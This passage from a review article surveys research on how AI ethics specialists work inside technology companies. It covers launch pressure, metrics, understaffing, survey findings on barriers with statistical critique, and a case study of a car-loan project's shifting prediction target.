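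The specialists generally found product teams friendly, which surprised some of them. But even friendly teams sometimes said they had no time, because senior leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations and no vice president wanted to hold up a colleague's launch. Teams often consulted specialists only after training a model, when major changes were hardly feasible. Specialists who joined a project at the design stage had better experiences, and several wanted senior leaders to require early involvement.

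Without such a requirement, they tried to persuade individuals. A specialist called Dave (all names are pseudonyms) found out who had the most influence in a product team and made sure that person was there when he presented results. Another, Kate, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Her approach avoids an argument, but several interviewees brought up cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature altogether, and a team that wants to launch an AI feature is unlikely to see that as an improvement.

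The second barrier Ali and colleagues identify is that ethics is difficult to express in numbers. Companies organise work around "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by them. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by letting people use the platform freely than by slowing them down. This nearly required predicting the future, the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing the evidence, and James never saw anyone succeed. Meanwhile, features that increased engagement went ahead by default. Someone once advised Dave that a single North Star metric for ethics, endorsed by the chief executive, would change everything. It might well, but Ali and colleagues also worry that specialists spend time trying to measure things that may not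 be measurable when they could be improving products.

Frequent reorganisations are the third barrier. Companies move people between teams to stay flexible, and James had three bosses in a three-month internship. He could not find out what colleagues had already tried, so he risked repeating it. Reorganisations probably harm specialists more than most employees, because a specialist, unlike a product manager, has little authority that comes with the job and may rely largely on relationships with people who have just moved elsewhere.

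Where companies have no dependable process for stopping a harmful launch, individuals bear the risk of trying to stop one. Dave had started the ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to act as whistleblower without protection. He thought companies gave this burden to people too junior for it. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that those most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups because they had experienced discrimination themselves. Some of the hostility she met reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and she felt she had to answer it graciously. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. The sample is too small to show how much greater the risk is for people like Ayesha, but a company could plausibly lose the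 specialists who care most because of these pressures.

Ali and colleagues do not think corporate ethics work is all for show. The specialists they interviewed sometimes got products changed, but success depended on whom they dealt with, and some gave up on indifferent teams. A few worked at companies with mandatory impact assessments, in which a "sensitive use" triggered a committee review, and they usually liked the system. Most had no such system and envied the formal checks their companies already ran for privacy and security.

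### What specialists can get into a product

Ahlawat and colleagues looked more closely at whether ethics work changes products, interviewing 26 people in the United States who did ethics work at eight companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. Half of the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell software to businesses. Five were contractors or volunteers, some of whom did work that their company had not paid anyone to do. The researchers deliberately left out legal and policy staff, which is a limitation because interviewees often described lawyers as their most powerful allies.

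Many of the specialists were trying to replace personal favours with routine procedures. At one company, they went from team to team asking people to take part in a voluntary check before release. The check later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders. Elsewhere, specialists developed a fairness measure for one product and then built it into the company's system for A/B testing, in which engineers show different users different versions of a product and compare the results. Engineers would then see fairness figures beside the business figures without having to ask for them. A specialist who had worked on such a measure said that including it did not ensure that people would act on it.

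Specialists relied on three arguments to get action. The most effective was regulation, and 13 of the 26 described setting priorities partly by legal risk. One said that if even one lawyer called something a legal requirement, executives could not override it, however much they disliked it. Others presented ethics as product quality, arguing, for example, that customers would not buy a language model that produced abuse or made things up. The third argument came from crises. During elections or a public scandal, companies gave specialists unusual freedom to change a model, and an emergency repair sometimes became a permanent project.

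Concerns that fit none of these arguments tended not to lead to action. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start work on a problem that carried no legal risk if fixing it would seriously harm the product. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that this was too small a share of content to affect its main targets. The quality argument is strongest where a problem affects many users, which is a serious weakness because fairness work often concerns small groups. The legal argument can also narrow the work. One specialist's team moved from transparency and explainability to compliance, and the specialist felt that the team now served the company more than the people using its products.

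Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. Specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem does not force a product team to give anything up. Before one generative AI product was released, specialists wanted to block certain sensitive requests and outputs that people might misuse. The product team considered the feature too exciting to restrict and kept it, but eventually accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Another company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. Companies already knew about some of the faults in generative AI products that made the news after release, but had not made them a priority.

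Formal procedures did help, since specialists at companies with compulsory reviews could require some repairs before release and schedule others for later. But at one company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, specialists brought in to work on a major launch learned that they had three months and that their findings would not change the release date. The study relies on specialists' memories rather than product records, so it does not establish how often each outcome occurred. Companies could find out by counting, as Ahlawat and colleagues suggest, how often a product change goes ahead despite pushing a bias measure past its threshold. This would be a fairly direct measure of means-ends decoupling.

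### Communication between roles and learning on the job

Some recommendations fail because the people involved do not understand one another. Ali and colleagues report that when specialists gave engineers software for comparing a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The question was natural for people used to working to targets, but often no law or agreed standard set one. The specialists took the question as the start of a discussion about what fairness required of the product, which did not give the engineers a number to test against.

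Wesley Deng and colleagues reviewed the research and found that engineers and data scientists often have no training in explaining a fairness audit to designers, managers or compliance staff. They also found that people from law, ethics and design struggle to turn a policy into instructions an engineer can follow. In interviews that Deng and others published in 2023, many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to do this, and designers and product managers underestimated how much work fairness testing takes.

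The 2023 study describes two ways specialists coped. In "bridging", they used teaching materials and documents to give product teams the concepts they lacked. In "piggybacking", they added ethics questions to a procedure that teams already followed, such as a privacy review. Piggybacking avoids a fight over a new procedure, but it does not ensure that anyone understands the questions. An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study tried a technical form of translation. The company could compare hundreds of groups of users, too many for a colleague to read through. The engineer's team therefore looked for summaries, such as how widely performance varied and which groups were outliers, but someone still had to decide how much variation was too much.

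Specialists often have to invent their methods. Without data on users' race or sex, some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. Specialists at one social media company instead created a measure of inequality between individual users' experiences, which requires no data about groups. Reducing that inequality may well help disadvantaged groups, but the measure alone cannot show whether the users who remain worst off belong disproportionately to one of them.

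In these conditions, people doing ethics work rely more on colleagues than on courses. Michael Madaio and others described in 2024 how practitioners learn the work on the job through mentors, peers and informal communities, and they urged companies to invest in all three. Much of this knowledge is held in memory and shared in conversation, so it can easily be lost in a reorganisation or a round of redundancies.

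### Understaffing and burnout

Across the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, ethics teams describe themselves as severely understaffed. They particularly lack designers, policy experts and people who deal with users, while companies assign most engineers to building models. The jobs are also insecure. Several people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had been dismissed by the time the study began or were dismissed after their interview. After a senior ethics employee at one company lost their job, a volunteer informally took on part of the work.

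Deng and colleagues cite six studies to support their claim that staff shortages are a major cause of burnout. Specialists wear themselves out doing work outside their formal roles to keep projects going. This explanation is plausible, particularly for people who must also stay on good terms with every team they criticise. But it rests mainly on what practitioners told interviewers, and Ahlawat and colleagues still list the emotional side of ethics work as a subject for future research. Without a comparison with other overworked technology employees, it is hard to tell how much of the exhaustion is specific to ethics work.

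### Changes since 2023

Ethics specialists now have more colleagues. Deng and colleagues contrast early studies, in which a few enthusiasts did ethics work on their own initiative, with studies published since 2023, which describe engineers, designers and policy analysts employed to do it. Fairness specialists have built regular testing procedures, and some practitioners' performance targets include documenting how models behave. Part of the contrast may come from how researchers find people. Ahlawat and colleagues, for instance, searched LinkedIn for profiles with headings such as "responsible AI", which finds people at companies that have created such jobs. Still, so many studies report the change that it is probably real.

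There is less evidence that specialists have gained power. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations, all of which had public commitments, governance frameworks and ethics initiatives. None openly dismissed the principles of responsible AI, but the people and bodies responsible for ethics had limited authority to change strategic decisions under pressure. Four cases are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the problem may be widespread wherever AI companies compete. The finding is consistent with what specialists said in 2023, when even those with established procedures could lose an argument about a launch. This research still lacks evidence from the laboratories that build the most advanced models, where specialists may have more authority or less.

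### How product teams see the specialists

Specialists have a reason to blame failure on a lack of support, because the other explanations include their own bad advice, poor timing and inability to persuade. They may also not know why they failed. Twelve of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said they saw little of how product teams made decisions. Neither that study nor the one by Ali and colleagues pairs a specialist's account of a dispute with the product manager's.

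Nine of the 26 specialists saw their job as supplying good analysis and did not think they were qualified to make the final decision. One of them was frustrated by the compromises that product teams made for speed but thought product managers should decide, because a model also had to be useful and affordable.

The few accounts from managers outside ethics teams suggest that many never deal with such a team. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it fits with product managers' own accounts of assuming that somebody else had checked. The researchers also interviewed a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product, that each product team had its own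 standards, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence is hard to share. His point about the team's size is a good one, however, and specialists who complain of understaffing would presumably agree.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted to spread ethics work to all its teams. They also interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team provided templates with step-by-step instructions, training and personal coaching, but one data scientist filled in only the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another,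 asked about ethical concerns after several project meetings, immediately said the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people had learned from news stories about race and gender to see no ethical risk in products that seemed to involve neither.

The governance team had staff, materials and outside help from the researchers, yet achieved very little, which counts against the simplest version of the specialists' complaint. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the main problem was motivation, though they studied only one organisation and were themselves working to promote the programme. The governance team also seems to have lacked the power to insist. Client deadlines came first, and data scientists did the minimum when their managers asked. One developer said she would use the assessment template only if the organisation made it compulsory. Another team completed its templates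 only after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

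## Surveys of how common each barrier is

Nahar and colleagues observed a single organisation, and interview studies seldom include more than a few dozen people, so researchers need larger surveys to measure how common each barrier is. These surveys often find that lack of knowledge is the most common barrier. Deng and colleagues cite six surveys that support this, and business leaders gave the same answer in a large recent poll. Few of those leaders reported a lack of executive support, although interviewees mention it constantly.

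### Who answered, and what they answered

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, combined six interviews with a survey of 54 people, which they circulated on social media and mailing lists. Fifteen respondents worked for start-ups, six for small or medium-sized enterprises, nine for large corporations and ten mainly for the public sector. Ninety-one percent of respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but fewer than two-thirds felt they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen to it, or that they had enough time to think about the ethical implications of their work.

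A year later, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI Ethics* on a survey of 99 practitioners and "lawmakers" (a label that includes lawyers) in 20 countries. They recruited respondents through industry contacts, law forums and social networks, and asked how far they agreed with 15 challenges taken from earlier research. Lack of ethical knowledge came first (81.8%), followed by a lack of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). Business interest came last, but 57% still agreed that it was a challenge. Respondents in this kind of survey can agree with every barrier on the list, so a high figure is weaker evidence than it appears.

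The same respondents also rated how badly seven of the challenges affected particular ethical principles, and this produced a different order. They had named lack of ethical knowledge most often, but only 60% thought it had a major or catastrophic effect on accountability, compared with 82% for "extra constraints", such as organisational politics and interference by management. Business interest was not among the seven, so its ranking by severity is unknown.

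In *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) asked 100 practitioners an open question about the main challenges or barriers they had met, then sorted the replies into themes. They recruited 17 respondents through social media and 83 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 71% of the sample had worked on AI for two years or less. The most common theme, at 41%, was human bias. Most of these respondents meant that developers have prejudices and pass them on to what they build. This explains how an AI product becomes unfair, but not why someone who notices the unfairness doesn't act on it, so many respondents seem to have answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers intended.

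*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) reports a much larger survey, of 414 people in 43 countries, conducted in August and September 2024. The researchers left ethics out of the description people read before agreeing to take part, so that those interested in it would not be the most likely to volunteer. They did not ask for a general ranking of barriers, but their results help in judging how much practitioners know about ethical principles. Of the 307 respondents who had worked on AI development, 92.3% said they were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, and 75.7% said the same of democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle. Respondents rated themselves, and recognising a principle is much easier than applying it.

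Baldwin and colleagues also asked developers which resources would help them build ethics into their work. About 60% chose guidelines and examples of good practice, and 55% chose working with ethicists and legal experts. Continuing education came last, at 39%, though developers may well need it.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index report, includes the survey with the most information on company leadership. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey polled business leaders in 2024 and 2025, across many industries and regions but not in China. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the earlier round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*, a summary by the website State of AI, reports that the later round covered about 500 organisations and took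 place in December 2025 and January 2026. *The New Priority of the Agentic Age*, by the software vendor CBOT, describes the respondents as executives responsible for AI governance and risk management.

### The shares side by side

The table shows the closest matches between the four surveys that asked about barriers. A dash means the researchers give no comparable figure. Three of the shares for Khan and colleagues (67%, 64% and 57%) combine their separate counts for practitioners and lawmakers.

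| Barrier | Stanford HAI: leaders who named it in 2025 (2024) | Khan and colleagues: respondents who agreed | Pant and colleagues: respondents who raised it unprompted | Morley and colleagues: respondents who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge or training | 59% (51%) | 82% ethical, 67% technical | 10%, understanding of AI | – |
| Budget, cost or resources | 48% (45%) | – | 13% | 31%, extra costs |
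| Lack of time | – | – | 13% | over a third |
| Law and regulation | 41% (40%), uncertainty | 70%, no legal frameworks | – | – |
| Technical limitations | 38% (32%) | – | – | – |
| Resistance or interference in the organisation | 26% (22%) | 64%, "extra constraints" | – | – |
| Lack of executive support, or of anyone who will listen | 14% (16%) | – | – | over a third |
| Business interest | – | 57% | – | – |
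| Human bias | – | – | 41% | – |

Differences between columns mostly reflect how the questions were asked. Missing knowledge scores 82% where people only had to agree with a statement, 59% where leaders picked the main obstacles from a list, and 10% where respondents had to think of it themselves. None of these is the "true" figure. Comparisons within a column are safer, though a survey that lists barriers will undercount any it leaves out.

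The leaders' answers about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, show how much survey results depend on the options offered. Asked what stood in the way of using agents at full scale, 62% named security and risk concerns. Technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty followed with 38% each, then gaps in tools and controls for responsible AI (36%), budget (34%), unclear business value (32%), immature suppliers (28%), organisational resistance (23%) and lack of executive support (9%). Knowledge and training, the leading obstacle to responsible AI, is missing because the published list for agents has no such option, not because leaders had become better informed.

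Leaders also name barriers to different goals in the two questions. In the question about responsible AI they name what prevents ethics work, whereas in the question about agents they name what prevents a wider rollout, and worries about risk count as a barrier. From the percentages alone, a high score for security and risk could mean that companies hold products back until they have dealt with the danger, which would be good news, or that leaders regard caution as a nuisance.

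### What a small survey can rank

If researchers pick 100 practitioners at random and 50 name lack of time as a barrier, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 9.8 percentage points, so the share among all practitioners could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. If 44 of the same 100 people name a lack of training, researchers cannot say with confidence which barrier is more common. The margin is about 13 points with 54 respondents and still more than four points with 500.

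Rankings based on small samples can depend on one or two people's answers. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 69 respondents agreed that a lack of legal frameworks was a challenge and 68 said the same about a lack of monitoring bodies, so one respondent separated second place from third. The researchers also point out that practitioners ranked the lack of monitoring bodies second and lawmakers ranked it fifth. But 23 of the 29 lawmakers agreed that it was a challenge, and one more would have moved it to fourth.

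Even the large poll of leaders is weak evidence for some of the changes between its two rounds. If the rounds were random samples of 750 and 500, a change would have to be about five points to be distinguishable from chance. The eight-point rise in knowledge gaps is clearly above that threshold, and the six-point rise in technical limitations is just above it. The other changes, including the fall in lack of executive support from 16% to 14%, could easily be due to chance.

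The formula also assumes a random sample, and none of these surveys had one. A survey of people who already follow AI ethics online will overstate concern no matter how many reply. The answers to Pant and colleagues' open question suggest how much recruitment can affect results. The paper lists 13 people who raised cost, and eight of them have participant numbers between 1 and 17. If the numbers follow the order in which people joined, nearly half of the 17 recruits from social media mentioned cost, compared with five of the 83 from Prolific. Paid panels can also produce unreliable answers. Baldwin and colleagues removed nine people from their Prolific sample, and 15 from the online forums, because their written answers looked AI-generated.

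Some of the published percentages also use a confusing denominator. Pant and colleagues report that 18.03% were aware of privacy as an ethical principle, and call this a majority. Respondents could choose several principles, and the percentages fit a total of 355 answers, of which 64 were for privacy, so at least 64 of the 100 practitioners knew about it. Khan and colleagues' overall figures are hard to reconcile with their breakdown, which covers 52 practitioners and 29 lawmakers. Of these 81 people, 80 agreed that ethical knowledge was lacking. For the overall figure of 81.8% to be right, only one of the other 18 respondents can have agreed, and none of the 18 can have agreed about legal frameworks or monitoring bodies. Perhaps these 18 people rejected nearly everything, but an error in the totals seems likelier, in which case agreement was even higher than reported.

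### Executives and interviewees

In 2025, only 14% of leaders named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle, whereas more than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review (about 75%) mention that companies do not make ethics work a priority. Some executives may be deceiving themselves or their pollsters, but the two figures can differ widely even if none are, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of papers.

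Suppose that one practitioner in 20 would say that ethics work is not a priority. In an interview study of average size, with 27 randomly chosen participants, the chance that nobody says so is 0.95^27, or about 25%. The barrier would therefore turn up in about 75% of studies, almost exactly the share the review found. If 14% of practitioners would mention it, it would turn up in 98%. Researchers do not choose interviewees at random, and they usually write about complaints they heard several times, so the real share of practitioners is probably well above 5%. Even so, the number of papers that report the barrier is consistent with the leaders' answers.

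Respondents who cite budget may also be describing the same barrier, since a product team with a tight budget still finds money for whatever its managers consider essential. When a company won't pay for bias testing, the executive in charge can call it a budget constraint, while the data scientist who wanted the test says the company doesn't care. Morley and colleagues' respondents found it hard to justify the extra time and money without a clear return, even though 14 of the 17 who thought ethical design cost more also thought it improved customers' trust.

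In 2025, 48% of leaders named budget as a barrier, 26% named organisational resistance and 14% named lack of executive support. An engineer might well describe any of these as a lack of priority. The share of leaders who named at least one of them could be as low as 48%, if everyone who named either of the other two also named budget, or as high as 88%, if no one named more than one. If all three count as organisational barriers, such barriers could be more common than gaps in knowledge, even by the leaders' own account. However, a shortage of money is not always a choice, since a company close to bankruptcy may value ethics work and have nothing to spend on it.

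The list of barriers that leaders chose from does not include speed or profit, the complaint that engineers and specialists make most often. It also omits guidance that is too abstract to use. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives' companies struggled with the guidelines that large technology firms publish because the advice did not correspond to stages of development. Executives evidently report some of the same difficulties as engineers when a survey gives them the chance.

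Leaders are also reporting partly on themselves. An executive who ticks "lack of executive support" is criticising close colleagues or their own work, whereas a shortage of training or money reflects badly on nobody in particular. This probably lowers the figure, but it's hard to tell by how much, because a head of AI governance may be willing to complain about the chief executive in an anonymous survey. The choice of respondents may affect the figure more than their honesty does. If CBOT's description is right, every company in the sample had an executive in charge of AI governance or risk, so companies where support was too weak to create such a job could not take part.

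Leaders and specialists may also mean different things by responsible AI. In 2025, 74% of those surveyed considered inaccuracy a relevant risk for their organisation and 72% cybersecurity, but only 30% considered equity and fairness relevant. The share actively working to reduce unfairness fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. An executive who pays for accuracy checks and security tests can sincerely say that responsible AI has full support, while a specialist in the same company who wants to compare results for men and women may get no support. This seems to be one of the better explanations for their conflicting accounts, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or mistaken.

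Smith and colleagues surveyed product managers and their coworkers, who cited a lack of resources or tools more often than a lack of training, the reverse of the leaders' poll. Practitioners' answers also conflict with each other. Morley and colleagues' survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns, while their interviewees said the opposite, though both groups were largely practitioners. This could be chance, since there were only six interviewees, but an interview also gives people more time than a tick-box does to remember an occasion when they kept quiet.

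The surveys are strong evidence that gaps in knowledge are common, since both executives and practitioners report them. They are much weaker evidence that executive support is adequate. To settle whether it is, researchers would have to give the same list of barriers to executives, product teams and ethics specialists in the same companies, and include an option such as "launch dates come first".

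### Start-ups and large companies

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups have more trouble than large technology companies in securing support for ethics work. They cite six studies, including one from 2021 by Keeley Crockett and others, in which people at small businesses and start-ups saw the value of checking their models for bias but had little room to do it, because they were trying to keep the company alive and had no specialist team to ask. This barrier differs somewhat from the one that engineers in large companies describe, since a start-up founder may have neither money nor staff to spare, while a manager at a large company may have the money and decide to spend it elsewhere.

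The poll of leaders gives figures by company size, but they concern spending. Of companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% expected to spend under $1 million on responsible AI, compared with 3% of companies with at least $30 billion. Of these largest companies, 22% expected to spend $50 million or more. The gap is smaller as a share of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue that spends $1 million on ethics work is spending 0.2% of its revenue, while one with $30 billion that spends $50 million is spending about 0.17%. The under-$1 billion group is also too broad to reveal much about start-ups.

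The absolute amount a company can spend matters for some kinds of work. An audit of a hiring model for bias needs data, software and someone who understands the statistics, whether the model has ten customers or ten thousand. A large company can spread this cost over many products, but a start-up with one product has to pay the full cost for that product, often before it earns anything.

Baldwin and colleagues found that people in companies with one to five employees and in those with more than 100 were the least familiar with ethical principles, though the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the smallest companies lack resources, while large ones leave such matters to policy teams. The second explanation would fit with the product managers in large companies who assumed that specialists had already checked. Company size was clearly related to familiarity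 with laws and official guidelines such as the EU AI Act.

Small companies have some advantages too. One manager in the survey, at a company with fewer than five workers, said it was easy to keep everyone up to date. An engineer with a concern can presumably also reach the decision-maker without going through layers of management, though this helps only if the decision-maker will listen. Morley and colleagues had 15 respondents from start-ups, too few to test any of this. In a random sample of that size, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

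### What leaders credit to policies and regulation

The share of leaders whose companies had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. More leaders also reported that such policies improved business operations (up from 32% to 36%), customer trust (26% to 30%) and business outcomes such as revenue (21% to 28%), and that they reduced AI incidents (17% to 25%).

Part of this increase reflects the spread of policies, because only companies with a policy can report benefits from one. Assuming that companies without policies reported no benefits, 42% of those with policies credited them with better operations in 2024 and 40% did in 2025. The figure for customer trust was 34% in both years. These were the two most commonly reported benefits, and there is no sign that policies became more effective at producing them. The share crediting policies with fewer incidents rose from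 about 22% to 28%.

A quarter of leaders credit their policies with reducing incidents, which is also odd because the share of organisations that reported any incident was 8% in both years. Some companies may have gone from a few incidents to none, and others may have credited the policy even though they had no incidents to begin with. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, but 8% of 500 organisations is only about 40, so a change in a few companies would make a large difference. According to CBOT, the respondents were also the people responsible for the policies.

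In 2025, 20% of respondents saw no significant effect from their policies, and 16% said that policies had slowed product releases, up from 12%. Slightly more, 19%, said that products reached the market faster. Product teams often resist ethics work because they expect delay. These figures are somewhat reassuring on that point, though a policy might avoid delay by requiring very little.

Leaders' ratings of their companies' maturity have a similar weakness, because a company can score higher by introducing procedures, whether or not they change its products. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale from one (basic practices developed) to four (comprehensive practices in full operation). Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Reuel and others that sets a more demanding standard, under which a mature company governs an AI system throughout its design and development instead of only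 monitoring its outputs.

Leaders also named the rules that influenced their decisions about responsible AI:

| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law) | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) | not asked | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST | not asked | 33% |
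| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None | 17% | 12% |

The most influential rule is a privacy law not written specifically for AI. This may help explain why practitioners know privacy better than any other principle. Morley and colleagues observe that companies must accept the cost of data protection but can treat more abstract principles as optional. The answers about the executive order call for some caution, because slightly more leaders cited an order in 2025 than the year before, even though President Biden's order lost its force early in 2025. They may have had a later order in mind or ticked whatever sounded familiar.

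Regulation therefore appears in these surveys both as a barrier and as a reason to act. Khan and colleagues' respondents, who answered before the EU passed its AI Act, complained about the absence of legal frameworks. Four years later, 41% of leaders complained of regulatory uncertainty. The two complaints are compatible, since a company that would welcome a clear rule may delay spending while lawyers argue about what a new one means. Among Baldwin and colleagues' respondents, 25% said that official rules and guidelines had a negative effect on their work, and 48% said they did not. Two-thirds expected regulation to have at least a somewhat positive influence on the future of technology in their field, and about a tenth expected a negative one. Those who objected mostly feared slower innovation and the cost of compliance, which some thought would fall hardest on small companies.

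## Observation of teams at work and repeated interviews

Surveys and interviews can only record concerns that people know they have. A team may decide who gets a loan offer while thinking of it as working around a gap in its data. If a researcher later asks about ethical concerns, the team's members can truthfully say they had none. A researcher who works alongside them can write down which options they considered, which they dropped and why. Interviewing the same people again after a few years can also give some idea of whether practice is changing, which a single interview cannot. Researchers have so far done little observation of teams at work and few repeated interviews.

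### How a car-loan project chose its target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) follow one data science project from a business goal to its abandonment. Passi worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a large American e-commerce company that they call DataVector. He led two other projects there, took part in many more, and collected over 400 pages of notes and more than 50 interviews.

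DataVector owned CarCorp (also a pseudonym), which collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores or little credit history. CarCorp sold these "leads" to car dealers, who decided whether to finance the buyers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. But a model can only predict something measurable, so the team first had to define "quality".

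Some people on the business side judged a lead by salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their financing.

CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but it seldom knew which ones dealers had approved, because dealers had little reason to share this information and few did. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without it. The teams then turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. American law kept CarCorp from obtaining anyone's exact score without consent, but its suppliers provided an approximate range for about a tenth of the leads. The teams now planned to predict the range for everyone else.

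The suppliers' ranges overlapped. One might use 476–525 and another 451–500, and a data scientist called Alex had to reconcile them. Business analysts said Alex only needed to sort people into above and below 500, because market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval.

Even this proved too hard, because many leads fell in the 476–525 range, on either side of the cut-off, where Alex's models did little better than chance. Free tax data on incomes and housing by postcode did not help. The team considered buying commercial credit data, but could not tell whether it would be useful without paying for it. Two months later the company halted the project.

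Each definition of quality would have hurt different people. Matching would have given most applicants a chance with some dealer, but the model would have learned any prejudice in dealers' past decisions. The cut-off would have hidden everyone below 500, including people some dealers would have financed. It might also have led dealers to consider applicants above 500 they would once have passed over. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, because that depends on whether one cares more about applicants' chances of getting any loan or about correcting dealers' biases.

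Two other risks seem at least as serious. Both versions define quality by what suits the dealer, but an applicant might define it as a loan they can afford to repay. The postcode data could also have brought race into the model, since ethics specialists elsewhere use postcodes as a rough substitute for race when they lack better data.

According to Passi and Barocas, the people on the project did not explicitly debate the ethics of what they were building. They changed the target because data were missing or expensive, and because two categories were easier to handle than many. As far as the paper shows, nobody raised an objection that a manager could have overruled. This fits Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument that the usual discussion of barriers starts too late, when somebody already has a concern.

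Someone interviewing the team afterwards could easily have missed all this. When a business analyst explained the failure to Passi that November, he said that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that the data cannot capture. He took for granted that the task was to sort people by credit score, although the original goal had been to get better leads. He could still describe the earlier definitions, but an outsider would have had no particular reason to ask about them.

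The harms in this case are hypothetical, because the product never launched. The researchers, not the team, saw the choice of target as an ethical matter. They picked this project because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, though they saw similar things in several other projects.

### Choices that nobody writes down

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) examines how people in a company come to trust a model. The paper calls the company DeepNetwork, but the dates, team size and the director's 30 years in the industry all match DataVector, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same company. The company's data scientists checked a model partly by reproducing its results, then had to negotiate with managers and analysts who judged it by other standards.

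Deng and colleagues also found from this fieldwork that the team kept too few records of how it had prepared the data for its models and why it had chosen particular performance measures. This left test results ambiguous and made the models' output hard to explain.

Poor records also weaken later checks. Suppose CarCorp had launched a model with the 500 cut-off and not recorded where the number came from. An auditor could measure how often the model put people on the wrong side of the cut-off and compare the error rates for men and women. But the auditor couldn't tell from those figures that the number rested partly on word of mouth, or that the team had once planned to match people with dealers instead. Reviewers at launch would have the same problem, because they couldn't consider an alternative they didn't know about.

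Observers can also notice what people leave out. Nahar and colleagues sat in on eight project meetings between July and October 2023, at the technology organisation that was trying to spread ethics work to all its teams. Ethics came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the governance team was invited. The presence of governance staff and outside researchers should have made people more likely to mention it, so this is fairly convincing evidence that project meetings rarely covered ethics. However, the organisation did not let the researchers record anything, and they saw only meetings and working sessions. People may have talked about ethics differently in informal conversations.

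### The same people three years later

Most claims about change compare one group of practitioners with a different group interviewed years later. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, comes closer to measuring change directly. She held 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 about decisions in which they saw reasonable arguments on both sides. Deng and colleagues write that the second round involved "the same 26 practitioners" as the first. If each interview within a round was with a different person, 26 people took part in both rounds, 29 only in 2020 and 17 only in 2023.

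The 26 interviewees believed that AI ethics had come to be treated as a more important issue, regardless of their own experience of ethics work. Because the same people took part in both rounds, this cannot be explained by recruiting a more conscientious group the second time, but it could still reflect who remained available. Developers who give up on a company sometimes leave, and people who leave the field are harder to interview again. ChatGPT also appeared between the two rounds, in late 2022, and made AI ethics everyday news, so developers may have noticed a change in public conversation more than in their companies.

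Deng and colleagues cite four other studies in which practitioners said they knew more about matters such as fairness and transparency than when they started working on AI. Because most people know more about their job after a few years in it, researchers would need to compare newcomers in 2024 with newcomers in 2019 to show that the industry has changed.

### A survey repeated

Deng and colleagues also rely on a survey, published in 2024, in which Marie Oldfield asked a new group of practitioners the questions from Holstein and colleagues' survey. More practitioners said fairness was a priority than in the earlier survey, and Deng and colleagues quote Oldfield's suggestion of "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness".

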